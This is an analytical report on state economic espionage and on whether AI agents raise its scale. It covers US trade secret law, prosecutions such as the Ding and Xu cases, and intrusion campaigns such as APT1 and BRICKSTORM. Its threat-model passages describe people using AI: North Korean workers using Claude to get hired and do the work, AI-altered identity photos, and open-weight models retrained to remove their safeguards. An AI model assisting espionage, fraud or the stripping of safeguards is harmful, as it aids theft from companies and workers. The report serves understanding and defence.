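# AI agents and economic espionage by states: what the evidence shows

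## What economic espionage is and the steps it takes

Economic espionage is the theft of trade secrets for the benefit of a foreign state or a body it controls. Some thieves are insiders, who have legitimate access and take or pass on secrets. Others work from outside by intrusion, which means unauthorised entry into an organisation's computer network. Both methods have always needed many skilled people to choose targets, gain access and read the stolen material. AI agents can now do some of this work. They are AI models that use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with little human direction between steps. If agents come to do much of this work, will states steal more, and will they gain more?

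A state that copies more files does not necessarily gain more, because it may lack the engineers to build anything from them. David Shedd, a former acting director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, regards the gain as settled in China's case. In his *Statement for the Record* to a House committee, Shedd (2026) called industrial espionage "a key variable explaining China's rapid economic ascent". He mentions rival explanations, including state planning and China's place at the centre of world manufacturing, but he does not estimate how the economy would have grown without the thefts, and a list of thefts cannot provide that estimate.

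### What counts as a trade secret

Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), a trade secret is business or technical information that meets two conditions. Its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because competitors do not know it and could not readily discover it by proper means. Information that its owner has not tried to protect is therefore not a trade secret in law, however valuable it is. The information can take almost any form, from formulas and prototypes to computer code. Courts have accepted locked rooms, confidentiality agreements and need-to-know access as reasonable measures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024).

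Some of what Shedd complains of, such as a Chinese firm's legal purchase of a start-up, is not theft. Reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how it works) and independent invention are also lawful. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, excludes the skills and talents that an employee develops at work, though facts the employee has memorised can still qualify. So a state commits no offence by hiring an engineer for her general ability, but it may if it hires her for the exact process settings she remembers from her last job. The instruction also extends protection to a novel compilation of facts, even if every fact in it is already public.

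Distillation, which here means training one AI model on another's outputs without the owner's permission, is harder to classify. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual survey of intrusions from Google's security firm Mandiant, lists it as a threat to intellectual property. But a model's outputs go to every paying customer, and the copier could argue that the exception for reverse engineering applies.

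### Two US offences, and the firm in the middle

Congress created two trade secret crimes in 1996. The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* provision, section 1831 of Title 18, covers anyone who steals, copies, receives, alters or destroys a trade secret while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, or an instrumentality or agent of one. Section 1832, theft of trade secrets, covers the same acts but does not require a link to a foreign government. Instead, the thief must intend to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and must intend or know that the owner will be harmed. The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce.

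An individual faces up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine under section 1831, compared with up to 10 years and normally $250,000 under section 1832. An organisation convicted under section 1831 can be fined up to $10 million or three times the value of the stolen secret, whichever is greater. That value includes the research costs the organisation avoided through the theft.

The two offences also differ in what counts as a benefit. The U.S. Department of Justice's *1133. 18 U.S.C. § 1832 Element Four*, a page of its archived manual for prosecutors, explains that a person who expects nobody to gain economically from the theft cannot be charged under section 1832. Under section 1831, a strategic or tactical advantage for the foreign state is enough. The Congressional Research Service notes that an intended benefit suffices, even if the state receives nothing. Where the charge is attempt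 or conspiracy, the information need not have been a real trade secret if the defendant reasonably believed it was one, according to the Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*. A conviction is therefore good evidence that someone took a secret for a state, or tried to, but not evidence of whether the state got any use out of it.

The thief's connection to a state can be close, loose or absent. An intelligence service may order the theft. A firm that the state favours may steal for its own profit in a sector the state wants to build up, possibly with the prospect of a subsidy. Or a foreign company may steal from another company for ordinary commercial reasons. The U.S. Department of Justice's *1128. 18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Four* quotes the Act's legislative history, under which the test is whether a government directs the company's activities in practice. A majority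 state shareholding does not settle the matter, and a firm in which the state holds only 10 percent can still face scrutiny. Without evidence of state sponsorship or "coordinated intelligence activity", prosecutors can charge a foreign company that steals only under section 1832, as they would a domestic thief.

Shedd thinks the legal definition needs reform. He argues that China has fused state and commercial interests, so the profit motive is itself one way the state collects secrets. He has a point about firms the state favours, which can serve a national plan without being told to. But a looser definition would also include foreign companies that steal only for themselves, and we could then learn little about what states do from a count of economic espionage cases.

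### The six steps

Whoever does the stealing, the knowledge has to pass through six steps before a state gains from it.

1. Choosing what to steal: officials and state planners decide which technologies the country lacks and wants.
2. Researching targets: analysts and recruiters work out which organisations hold the technology, which employees can reach it and where it is stored.
3. Gaining access: hackers enter the network, or intelligence officers and recruiters win over an insider.
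4. Finding and copying: the hacker or the insider picks out the valuable files from everything else and takes copies away.
5. Sorting and understanding: linguists, analysts and engineers translate the haul, discard most of it and make sense of the rest.
6. Putting to use: engineers and managers in companies, institutes or the arms industry turn the information into a working product or process, which economists call absorption.

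The fullest public descriptions of this division of labour concern China, and they rely heavily on American indictments. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, by ITIF, a Washington think tank that wants firmer countermeasures, traces China's choice of targets to published state plans: the 863 Program of 1986, a science and technology programme of 2006, and Made in China 2025, which set out ten high-value sectors. It says China gains access through civilian intelligence officers, army hacking units, private contractors and employees attracted by talent programmes. American prosecutors alleged in one case that intelligence officers had also worked with university staff to find hackers, as well as linguists to interpret the stolen material.

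The linguists are a useful detail because accounts of espionage tend to leave out what happens after the break-in. Stolen engineering documents in a foreign language are useless until somebody reads them. Speeding up any one step helps only as far as the other steps keep up.

Sabotage means deliberately damaging or disrupting a rival's equipment, software or production. It shares its first three steps with espionage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a government-backed scientific review by more than 100 experts, defines a cyberattack in its glossary as a malicious attempt to gain access, for example "in order to steal or destroy information". Thieves and saboteurs get in the same way. Once inside, a thief usually wants the target to keep running so that it goes on producing secrets. A saboteur has to learn enough about the equipment to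 damage it, but the state behind the attack doesn't have to absorb any stolen knowledge afterwards, so even a state that could never use what it stole can carry out sabotage.

Theft and sabotage can use the same route in, so a newly discovered intruder might be there for either. American trade secret law covers only part of the damage from sabotage. Sections 1831 and 1832 both punish altering or destroying a trade secret, but neither lists wrecking a production line.

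### What AI agents bring

Between instructions, an AI agent does the work itself, whereas a chatbot leaves it to the user. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent as a model with additional software that gives it memory, a web browser and the use of a computer, so that it can plan and act towards a goal that a person has set in plain language. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda that more than 100 scientists, officials and company researchers discussed, has a similar definition and also includes agents that delegate tasks to other agents. Delegation could let one operator run many lines of espionage work at once, each of which used to need its own trained person.

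Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it, and it can come as speed, scale or depth. An agent might research a target in an hour instead of a week. The same staff might pursue fifty companies instead of five, or read every stolen document instead of a sample. Researchers measure uplift by comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only, say, the internet, and the result depends heavily on which people they compare. A novice who could not break into anything alone may gain a great deal. A military hacking unit already employs good programmers, so results from novices are weak evidence of what it would gain, and its gain may be mostly in scale.

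A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut users off. It cannot do this with an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can reverse such a release, and that users can retrain the model to remove its protections. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that scientists broadly expect offensive cyber skills at the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to spread, in some cases through open models with ineffective safeguards, and to cause disruption within months. An intelligence service that fears exposure has reason to prefer an open-weight model, and AI companies' misuse reports will not include what it does with one.

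### Threat models and the evidence for them

A threat model describes an attack in advance. It sets out who attacks, what they want, which steps they must complete, and where defenders can stop them. Suppose an intelligence service wants a chipmaker's process recipes. It has patience, hackers and a domestic industry waiting for the results, and it must complete all six steps. A small rival that wanted the same chipmaker's customer list but had no hackers would probably approach a salesperson, and the list would need hardly any absorption. Better network security would help a lot against the intelligence service but hardly at all against the rival.

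When attempts to gain access take few resources, an attacker can make many of them. If each has a 1 percent chance of success, ten attempts give the attacker roughly a 10 percent chance of getting in at least once, and a hundred give about 63 percent. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which overstates the attacker's chances wherever a failed attempt puts the defender on guard. Still, a defence that looked adequate against a handful of attempts may fail against hundreds, unless it makes the route impossible.

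Six kinds of evidence help show how much AI agents change espionage: court cases, investigators' reports on intrusions, historical and economic studies of what happened to stolen knowledge, cases of sabotage, AI companies' reports on misuse of their own platforms, and controlled tests of agents. They share the weakness that undetected thefts leave no record, and a theft can go undetected because the owner still has the secret after a thief copies it.

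Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on the firm's own investigations, put the median dwell time in 2025 at 14 days for all cases and 122 days for espionage. Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and its discovery, so both figures exclude intrusions that nobody has found. Even a discovered theft can be hard to reconstruct. Kutscher warns that the standard practice of keeping network logs for 90 days leaves victims unable to tell how a long-term intruder got in. With a median of 122 days, at least half of the espionage cases outlasted such logs. Some intruders also erase the evidence.

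Attribution means working out who is behind an operation and whether a state directed it. More cases of economic espionage go unidentified at this step. A company may know that someone copied its designs but never learn on whose behalf, so nobody can say whether it was economic espionage or ordinary theft.

In controlled tests, researchers see everything the agent does, so no records are missing, but no one can check the results against operations that went unnoticed. Claims about undetected theft can also be impossible to check. For example, Shedd repeats former Attorney General Eric Holder's remark that companies affected by trade secret theft either know it or do not. This would be true however much theft there was, so it is a poor guide to the amount.

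Recorded thefts are a minimum and an unrepresentative sample, because investigators catch careless insiders and clumsy intruders more often than competent ones. A drop in recorded thefts may also be misleading. When recorded Chinese intrusions fell sharply in the middle of the last decade, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom ITIF quotes, cautioned that the hackers might have become stealthier. Similarly, if AI agents make intruders harder to detect, recorded theft could fall while actual theft rose.

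## Court cases: insiders, recruiters and false employees

Court cases are the best-tested part of the record on economic espionage, because defendants in criminal trials have the motive and the opportunity to challenge the evidence. But cases are few and slow, and prosecutors can prove a theft without proving a foreign state's role in it, which is roughly what happened in the best-known recent American case.

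### Linwei Ding and Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese-born software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that lets thousands of AI chips run together as one supercomputer. He had a recruiter, but no Chinese official seems to have chosen his targets. According to a detailed account of the trial in The Wire China, Ding and the recruiter began exchanging messages in August 2020, and by early 2022 the recruiter had put him in touch with six Chinese companies, to little effect. One thought he knew too little about developing graphics chips. Another worried that Google's engineers adapt badly elsewhere because Google builds so much of its own infrastructure.

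In April 2022 the recruiter introduced Ding to the chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi, a start-up that needed a chief technology officer. They spoke in May. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding uploaded confidential Google files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Rongshu made him a formal offer in June 2022, worth about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and stock.

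Prosecutors said Ding took 1,255 documents, some 14,000 pages in all, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. The charges rested on 105 of those documents, which ran to more than 2,000 pages. They covered the design of Google's own AI chips, its systems for graphics chips, a custom network card and the software that divides work among thousands of chips. An outside team would have had to learn that these documents existed, break into the network and work out which ones mattered. Ding's job gave him authority to read them, which spared him most of that work.

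The last two steps went much worse. The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding passed the files to anyone, or that he opened them after uploading them. He did download them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. Steve Novak, an expert witness, testified that it was "very implausible" that anyone could rebuild Google's system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents. Novak was testifying for the defence, but the company that feared Google engineers adapt badly had made much the same point. The documents describe a system that depends on everything else Google has built.

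Ding used Google's name when seeking investment. In April 2023 he and Rongshu's chairman pitched to several of China's best-known investors, but none invested. One asked for a fuller technical explanation before it could judge whether the plan would work. Ding then left Rongshu, founded a company called Shanghai Zhisuan Technology and won a place at MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that took 7 percent of the firm. Prosecutors said the product in his demonstration video was Google's technology, not his own. In November, when Zhisuan had two full-time employees and one part-timer, he claimed on stage in Beijing to be one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build such a computing platform.

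Google could have caught Ding a few weeks earlier than it did. In early December 2023 its security staff noticed he had uploaded 66 files to a personal account. An investigator interviewed him by video. Ding said he had no plans to leave and signed a declaration that he had deleted any confidential material. The investigator closed the case without knowing about his far larger uploads of the previous year. In late December someone outside the company, who has never been publicly identified, told Google about the Beijing presentation. Google then searched Ding's activity history and found the larger uploads, nineteen months after they began.

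Google's logs contained evidence against Ding, but nobody had a reason to check them. Google's security staff testified that the software tracking transfers from company devices records six million events a day. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, called the company's handling of insider threats "horrific". The FBI searched Ding's house on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

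### Why Ding's espionage convictions fell

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury took less than three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts, seven of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. The conviction on those charges lasted less than seven months.

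Prosecutors charged Ding with thefts between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that he wanted to help the Chinese state came from the following autumn. By then he was reporting that a state-owned group in Shanghai would invest 10 million yuan in his company, and he was listing a state-owned supercomputer maker and a government think tank as prospective customers. He had also applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. Section 1831 requires that intent to accompany the theft, so what Ding hoped for in November 2023 could not settle whether he had it during the thefts.

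Prosecutors answered first that a jury could reasonably infer that Ding had the plan from May 2022. Judge Vince Chhabria said at a hearing in May 2026 that this was "too great a leap", according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. Prosecutors also argued that the December 2023 download was part of the same crime, and that by then there was evidence of intent. Chhabria did not see how Ding could steal documents again by moving them from one place to another. At a second hearing, in June, he added that prosecutors had never presented the download to the jury as a theft.

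Later that month he upheld the seven theft convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes his finding of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan. Then, on 20 August, he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He saw no indication that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government or that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in it. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as saying the evidence merely suggested that by late 2023 "he developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

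The ruling also described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, conclude from this that a thief's incompetence can make it harder to prove that he was stealing for a government.

The acquittal is narrower than it may sound. Chhabria had earlier refused to dismiss the espionage charges, and Courthouse News quotes his reasoning that section 1831 does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft. The Justice Department's own manual sets a stricter standard. So a prosecutor who could show that a defendant had the same intentions before the copying began might well win. The jury's view was not absurd either, because someone who offers state-owned laboratories a copy of Google's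 supercomputer is offering them a benefit, even if he hopes to be paid for it. On the evidence, though, Ding is best counted as an ordinary thief who looked for state customers afterwards.

On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced the former Google engineer to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports restitution of nearly $190,000 and a fine of $2,500. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000 but otherwise agrees.

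On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities connected with MiraclePlus, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions law covers foreign parties that take part in or benefit from a significant theft, so the department did not have to prove the intent that prosecutors had failed to prove. It sanctioned MiraclePlus even though prosecutors had alleged that Ding deceived the company as well as Google. Beijing expressed strong opposition, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and China's commerce ministry separately did the same. Ding was by then appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

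### Xu Yanjun and GE Aviation

Xu Yanjun worked directly for the state, as an officer in the Jiangsu branch of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. American prosecutors said that from at least 2013 he had pursued employees of leading aviation companies, using false names and the cover of universities and science associations. His best-known target was GE Aviation in Ohio, which makes jet engine fan blades and casings from composite materials. Prosecutors said that no other company had managed to copy these parts.

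The approach to GE began in March 2017, when an official at a Nanjing university messaged one of the company's engineers on LinkedIn and invited him to give a talk there. The engineer went that spring, with his expenses covered and a fee of $3,500. Xu met him under a false name, posing as a representative of a provincial science association. The FBI found out about the trip later that year, and the engineer agreed to cooperate. Xu then asked for design information and a list of the files on the engineer's work computer, and the engineer sent him material that GE had approved. In April 2018 Xu travelled to Belgium, expecting to meet the engineer and collect more, and Belgian police arrested him.

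The United States obtained Xu's extradition that October. A jury in Cincinnati convicted him in November 2021 of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and trade secret theft, and a year later the judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The Chinese state's role in this case is as well established as it is ever likely to be in open court, but the state got very little information about GE's fan blades. China's foreign ministry called the accusations fabricated. Xu served only part of the sentence because President Biden granted him clemency in November 2024, around the time China released three Americans.

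The Xu case involved more labour than the Ding case. Xu's operation took more than a year to reach one engineer, and it needed an intelligence officer, a university willing to lend its name, people to run the correspondence, and money for travel. An AI system could plausibly have found the engineer and written the messages, but it could not have hosted him in Nanjing, and the plan depended on winning his trust in person.

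### Chenguang Gong and the missile sensors

A company in the Los Angeles area that develops infrared sensors hired Chenguang Gong in January 2023 to manage chip design. Between about 30 March and 26 April, the day the company dismissed him, he copied more than 3,600 files to personal storage devices. The Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison* says the files included blueprints for sensors that detect nuclear missile launches from space and for others that warn military aircraft of heat-seeking missiles. It puts the value of the secrets at hundreds of millions of dollars. It does not explain how the company discovered the copying. Investigators later found some of the files on devices they seized from his temporary home.

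Gong, whose copying lasted about four weeks, pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft. He was sentenced to 46 months in prison, nearly four times Ding's sentence, fined $100,000 and ordered to pay $77,408 in restitution.

The case's link to China comes from Gong's past. Between about 2014 and 2022, while working for several American technology companies, he applied many times to Chinese talent programmes, which offer scientists and engineers abroad money and other support to bring their skills to China. One proposal included a video showing the model number of a sensor that a former employer had developed. In a 2019 email he wrote that he "took a risk" by travelling to China, because he worked for an American military firm. Prosecutors argued at sentencing that the 2023 thefts were the culmination of a long pattern of stealing to benefit China's military.

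That may be right, but it is one side's argument at a sentencing, and Gong pleaded guilty only to theft. He may also have wanted the files for a new job, since he copied more than 1,800 of them after accepting a position with one of the company's main competitors. Gong's applications came before the theft, whereas Ding's dealings with Chinese state bodies came too late to prove what he intended when he stole. Still, nobody has publicly shown what Gong meant to do with these particular files.

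### A Russian buyer, and a Saudi connection

Most of the American cases involve China, but not all. Peter Williams, an Australian, ran a division of the defence contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools for the United States and its allies. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to two counts of trade secret theft. Over about three years he had sold at least eight components of those tools to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency. Prosecutors put the company's loss at $35 million. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

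Discovery was slow here too, because when the company learned in 2024 that one of its products had leaked, it put Williams in charge of the inquiry.

The broker, which trades as Operation Zero, openly offers its hacking tools to the Russian government. On 24 February 2026 the State Department sanctioned the firm, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. This was the first use of the law that the department later applied to Ding's network, as King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) explains. The charge against Williams did not require proof that a Russian agency received the tools. If one did, it would have had little trouble with the sixth step, because a hacking tool is close to a finished product and buyers with skilled hackers can use it quickly.

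In a more recent case, still unproven, prosecutors allege that a former OpenAI engineer hid a recording device in an executive conference room. A court ordered him to stay in custody after they argued that he had "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia", according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. They made that argument in a motion for detention, where the usual concern is that a defendant will flee, and it does not amount to a claim that the Saudi state wanted the recordings.

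### Recruitment online: warnings and proven cases

Western security services say that approaches like the one to GE's engineer are now common and mostly happen online. The FBI warned about virtual recruitment in April 2026. Ken McCallum, director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in 2023 that Chinese agents had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. In November 2025 MI5 alerted members of Parliament and their staff to the LinkedIn profiles of two supposed headhunters who, it said, were acting for the Ministry of State Security. The Chinese embassy in London dismissed this as "pure fabrication".

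The figure of 20,000 counts approaches, not recruits, and MI5 has not published the evidence behind it or said how many people replied. The number could still be right, because a security service sees things that it cannot put before a court. But it comes from a warning, and no opposing side has had a chance to test it, as one would in a trial.

Courts have confirmed the method in far fewer cases. Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean, pleaded guilty in Washington in 2020 to acting as an illegal agent of Chinese intelligence. He had set up a fake consultancy, advertised jobs and collected more than 400 CVs, most of them from American military and government staff with security clearances. He paid a few of the people he met online to write reports. In the other case, a recruiter first contacted Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer, on LinkedIn and then introduced him to Chinese intelligence. Mallory was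 sentenced to 20 years in prison in 2019. Both cases concerned government information, not trade secrets, so they show that the method is used but not how much commercial theft results from it.

Yeo collected 400 CVs but found only a handful of people who wrote anything, and had to read the CVs, choose the promising candidates and keep up a conversation with each. Today's AI models could do much of that sifting and correspondence for one recruiter across thousands of candidates. This may not make candidates more likely to pass on secrets, since the people who wrote for Yeo did so partly because they were short of money or unhappy at work.

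Ordinary recruiters also make espionage harder to identify. The recruiter who found Ding his job at Rongshu did what headhunters normally do, and nothing in the trial reports suggests that he worked for the state. Companies that treat every approach from a Chinese recruiter as espionage would mostly suspect people who are trying to fill a vacancy.

### North Korean remote workers

North Korea can get insiders into Western companies without recruiting existing employees. Its IT workers apply for remote jobs under false or stolen identities, and those who are hired receive a laptop, a password and a salary from the company. In practice they are insiders, although they got their access by fraud.

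Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who helped North Korean IT workers pass as US residents, was sentenced in July 2025 to 102 months in prison for fraud, identity theft and money laundering. The operation she assisted had placed workers at more than 300 American companies and brought in over $17 million. The scheme's main purpose was to earn wages for North Korea's heavily sanctioned government, and the theft of trade secrets was secondary. The Justice Department said in June 2025 that an overseas participant in a related scheme had copied technical data, some of it under export control, from a California defence contractor that develops AI equipment. Earlier that year the FBI warned that some workers had copied their employers' source code and threatened to release it unless they were paid.

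False employees sometimes steal code. The public cases do not show how often that code reaches North Korean engineers who can use it, rather than serving as leverage for a ransom.

The use of AI is also best documented in this area, although little of the evidence comes from trials. KnowBe4, an American security training company, hired one of these workers in 2024 after he passed four video interviews and a background check with a stolen identity and a stock photograph he had altered with AI. The company caught him within hours of his laptop's arrival, when he began loading malicious software. Microsoft reported in 2025 that the workers were using AI to alter photographs on identity documents and were experimenting with voice-changing software.

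Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean operators had used its Claude models to prepare job applications, get through technical interviews and then do the daily work. Some appeared unable to write basic code or correspond professionally in English without Claude. Anthropic can see only what happens on its own platform, and no court has tested its account. North Korea used to spend years training people for this work, which limited the number of jobs it could hold. If Anthropic's account is accurate, a model that does the employee's work removes much of that limit.

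In the behaviour that these companies describe, a person holds the job, sits in the meetings and turns to the model for help, which is still some way from autonomous spying. So far, AI has lowered the skill needed to occupy an insider's position.

### What court records leave out

Chance played a part in exposing each of these thefts. An anonymous tip exposed Ding, who would otherwise probably have been in Beijing a week or so later. In the case against Xu, the FBI learned of the engineer's trip in time to persuade him to cooperate. A leaked product eventually led to Williams, through an inquiry he was running himself. Even at trial, prosecutors have little evidence of intent if the thief wrote nothing down before he started copying.

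The record also depends on which cases prosecutors choose to bring. Chhabria remarked in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Until 2022, the Justice Department ran a dedicated programme against Chinese economic espionage, the China Initiative. An agency that looks hardest at one country will find more cases there, whatever the true distribution. The Chinese cases can still be valid, but a count of convictions by country is a poor measure of which states steal most.

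The organisations that stand to gain usually escape conviction. In 2024 a federal judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned Chinese chipmaker, of economic espionage and conspiracy to steal trade secrets, the Daily Journal reported. In July 2026 the Justice Department abandoned its case against the Pangang Group companies, which it had accused of a decades-long scheme to obtain DuPont's method for making a white pigment. According to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, this was the first prosecution of a Chinese state-owned enterprise under the 1996 Act, and the government dropped it mid-trial and cannot bring it again. A jury had convicted Walter Liew, the American businessman who sold the pigment technology to Pangang, in 2014. A state-owned company abroad can wait out a prosecution more easily than an individual in the United States, who can be brought to court and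 imprisoned.

An insider works in the victim's country, uses the victim's equipment, and has a name, a salary and a home that the police can investigate. Someone who breaks into the network from abroad is usually out of their reach. The United States indicted five Chinese military officers in 2014 for hacking American manufacturers, and none of them has stood trial. Court records therefore probably overstate the share of economic espionage committed by disloyal employees.

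Court evidence on AI also lags by years. The jury that convicted Ding in January 2026 considered uploads that began in 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT. The public accounts of the Ding, Xu, Gong and Williams cases mention no AI agent doing any of the stealing, as expected, because most of these thefts took place before capable agents existed. If insiders began using agents to search and sort their employers' files this year, the first verdicts might not arrive until the end of the decade.

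## Network intrusions and how long they go unseen

Hackers working from abroad seldom appear in court, so most of the public record on intrusions comes from the security companies that victims hire to investigate. These companies' reports give more detail than court files about how long the intruders stayed and what they copied, but their evidence about who sent the intruders is weaker because no defendant has the chance to challenge it.

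### APT1: 141 victims and one army unit

Mandiant's *APT1* (2013), an unusually full account of a single group, reports that the group had broken into at least 141 organisations in 20 industries since 2006, 115 of them in the United States. The group returned to each network over months or years to copy blueprints, manufacturing processes, test results, pricing documents and senior managers' emails. It took 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one organisation in ten months.

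APT1 kept its access for 356 days on average, and in one case for four years and ten months. Mandiant could calculate the average for only 91 of the victims, because at the other 50 the group was still active or Mandiant could not tell when it had last been there. The true average was probably higher, because the earliest traces of many intrusions had already disappeared.

Mandiant concluded that APT1 was Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, based in Shanghai. The intruders nearly always connected from Shanghai addresses, on computers set to Chinese, and the unit recruited English speakers trained in network operations. Mandiant thought the only other possibility, an unlikely one, was that a second secret organisation with the same resources was doing the same work just outside the unit's gates. China's defence ministry had already called it "unprofessional and groundless" to accuse its military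 without conclusive evidence. In 2014 the United States indicted five of the unit's officers.

Mandiant estimated that APT1 had at least dozens of operators and possibly hundreds. It expected them to be supported by linguists, researchers, malware authors, industry experts who turned requests into tasks, and staff who passed the stolen material to whoever had requested it. Mandiant inferred this workforce from the scale of the thefts and did not observe it. In January 2011 alone, the group broke into at least 17 new organisations while still stealing from earlier ones. Mandiant had no direct evidence of who received the files or how anyone read so many.

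Across all the cases Mandiant investigated in 2011, not only those involving APT1, 94 percent of victims learned of the breach from an outsider, according to its *M-Trends* report.

### Cloud Hopper: through the supplier

A group that investigators call APT10 broke into managed service providers, the firms that run other companies' computer systems, to reach many companies without attacking each one. Providers have standing connections to their clients' networks, so an intruder inside a provider can move on to its clients. PwC and BAE Systems, which had been helping victims since late 2016, exposed the campaign in spring 2017. In *Operation Cloud Hopper* (2017), they judged that a China-based group, "almost certainly" APT10, was responsible.

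Dark Reading's *Chinese APT10 Hacking Group Suspected of Global Campaign Targeting MSPs* reports that the attacks affected 15 countries. It dates their start to 2016, or possibly 2014 in some cases, so the earliest may have gone on for more than two years before they became public. BAE Systems said that the group had compromised several major providers. The number of countries is a poor guide to how many clients were robbed, and PwC and BAE Systems cautioned that they had probably seen only part of the activity. The intruders sought clients' intellectual property and other sensitive data, but how much they got is much less clear than in the APT1 case.

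The clients mostly depended on others to tell them about the intrusion, since they had little chance of noticing an intruder who arrived over a connection they had approved. PwC and BAE Systems worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to notify the providers and the organisations they knew to be affected.

The United States later indicted two Chinese men as members of APT10, and Britain, Australia and New Zealand said that the group acted for the Chinese government. CCDCOE's *Operation Cloudhopper (2017)*, an entry in a legal reference work from a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, records an alleged tie to the Tianjin bureau of the Ministry of State Security. China denied involvement. If the governments are right, the campaign continued after the 2015 agreement in which China and the United States promised not to hack for commercial secrets.

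### BRICKSTORM: 393 days on average

BRICKSTORM is malicious software that gives an intruder a hidden way back into a network. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes intrusions in the United States that Mandiant had been investigating since March 2025, most notably at law firms, online software providers, outsourcing companies and technology firms. The intruders stayed undetected for 393 days on average. Google attributes the activity to a group it labels UNC5221 and to closely related groups with suspected links to China. Google did not say how many victims there were.

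The intruders mainly wanted email. In some cases they read the mailboxes of developers and system administrators, and in others those of people whose work was of economic or intelligence interest to China. They also logged in to companies' internal code repositories and downloaded whole projects. Yoder and colleagues suggest that stolen code could help the group find new flaws in widely used products, and that a foothold at a software provider could give it access to the provider's customers, as happened in Cloud Hopper.

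Several victims learned of the intrusion only from old backups, because the intruders had already removed the malware from the live systems. Other victims may still not know they were breached. According to Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years*, Google expected companies to keep finding traces for at least two more years.

Comparing BRICKSTORM's 393 days with APT1's 356 does not show that detection failed to improve in twelve years, because Google wrote about BRICKSTORM for being exceptionally hard to find. The 393 days are also an average, which a few very long cases can raise, whereas the 122 days that Mandiant gives for espionage as a whole in 2025 are a median.

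### UNC6508: two years in a medical research network

The most recent of these campaigns lasted even longer at the one victim whose history Google has published. Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair (2026) report in *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor* that a group they call UNC6508 broke into a server at a North American medical research institution in September 2023. Three months later, the group installed software that recorded users' passwords. More than a year after that, it used those passwords to take over an administrator's account and arranged for emails on chosen subjects to be secretly sent to an outside mailbox. The activity continued until November 2025, 26 months after the break-in.

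The subjects included American military operations in the Indo-Pacific, artificial intelligence, uncrewed vehicles, offensive cyber programmes and medical research. One search term was chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that broke out in China's Guangdong province in July 2025. Several terms were misspelled, so Whitsell and colleagues infer that a person kept the list by hand. So people chose the subjects and a simple filter sorted the messages, which takes far less labour than reading whole mailboxes but misses any message that uses other words.

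Much of that list is ordinary military intelligence, and not all university research is a trade secret. The case is still relevant to economic espionage because the group entered research networks to collect unpublished knowledge, and would presumably use the same methods against a drug company.

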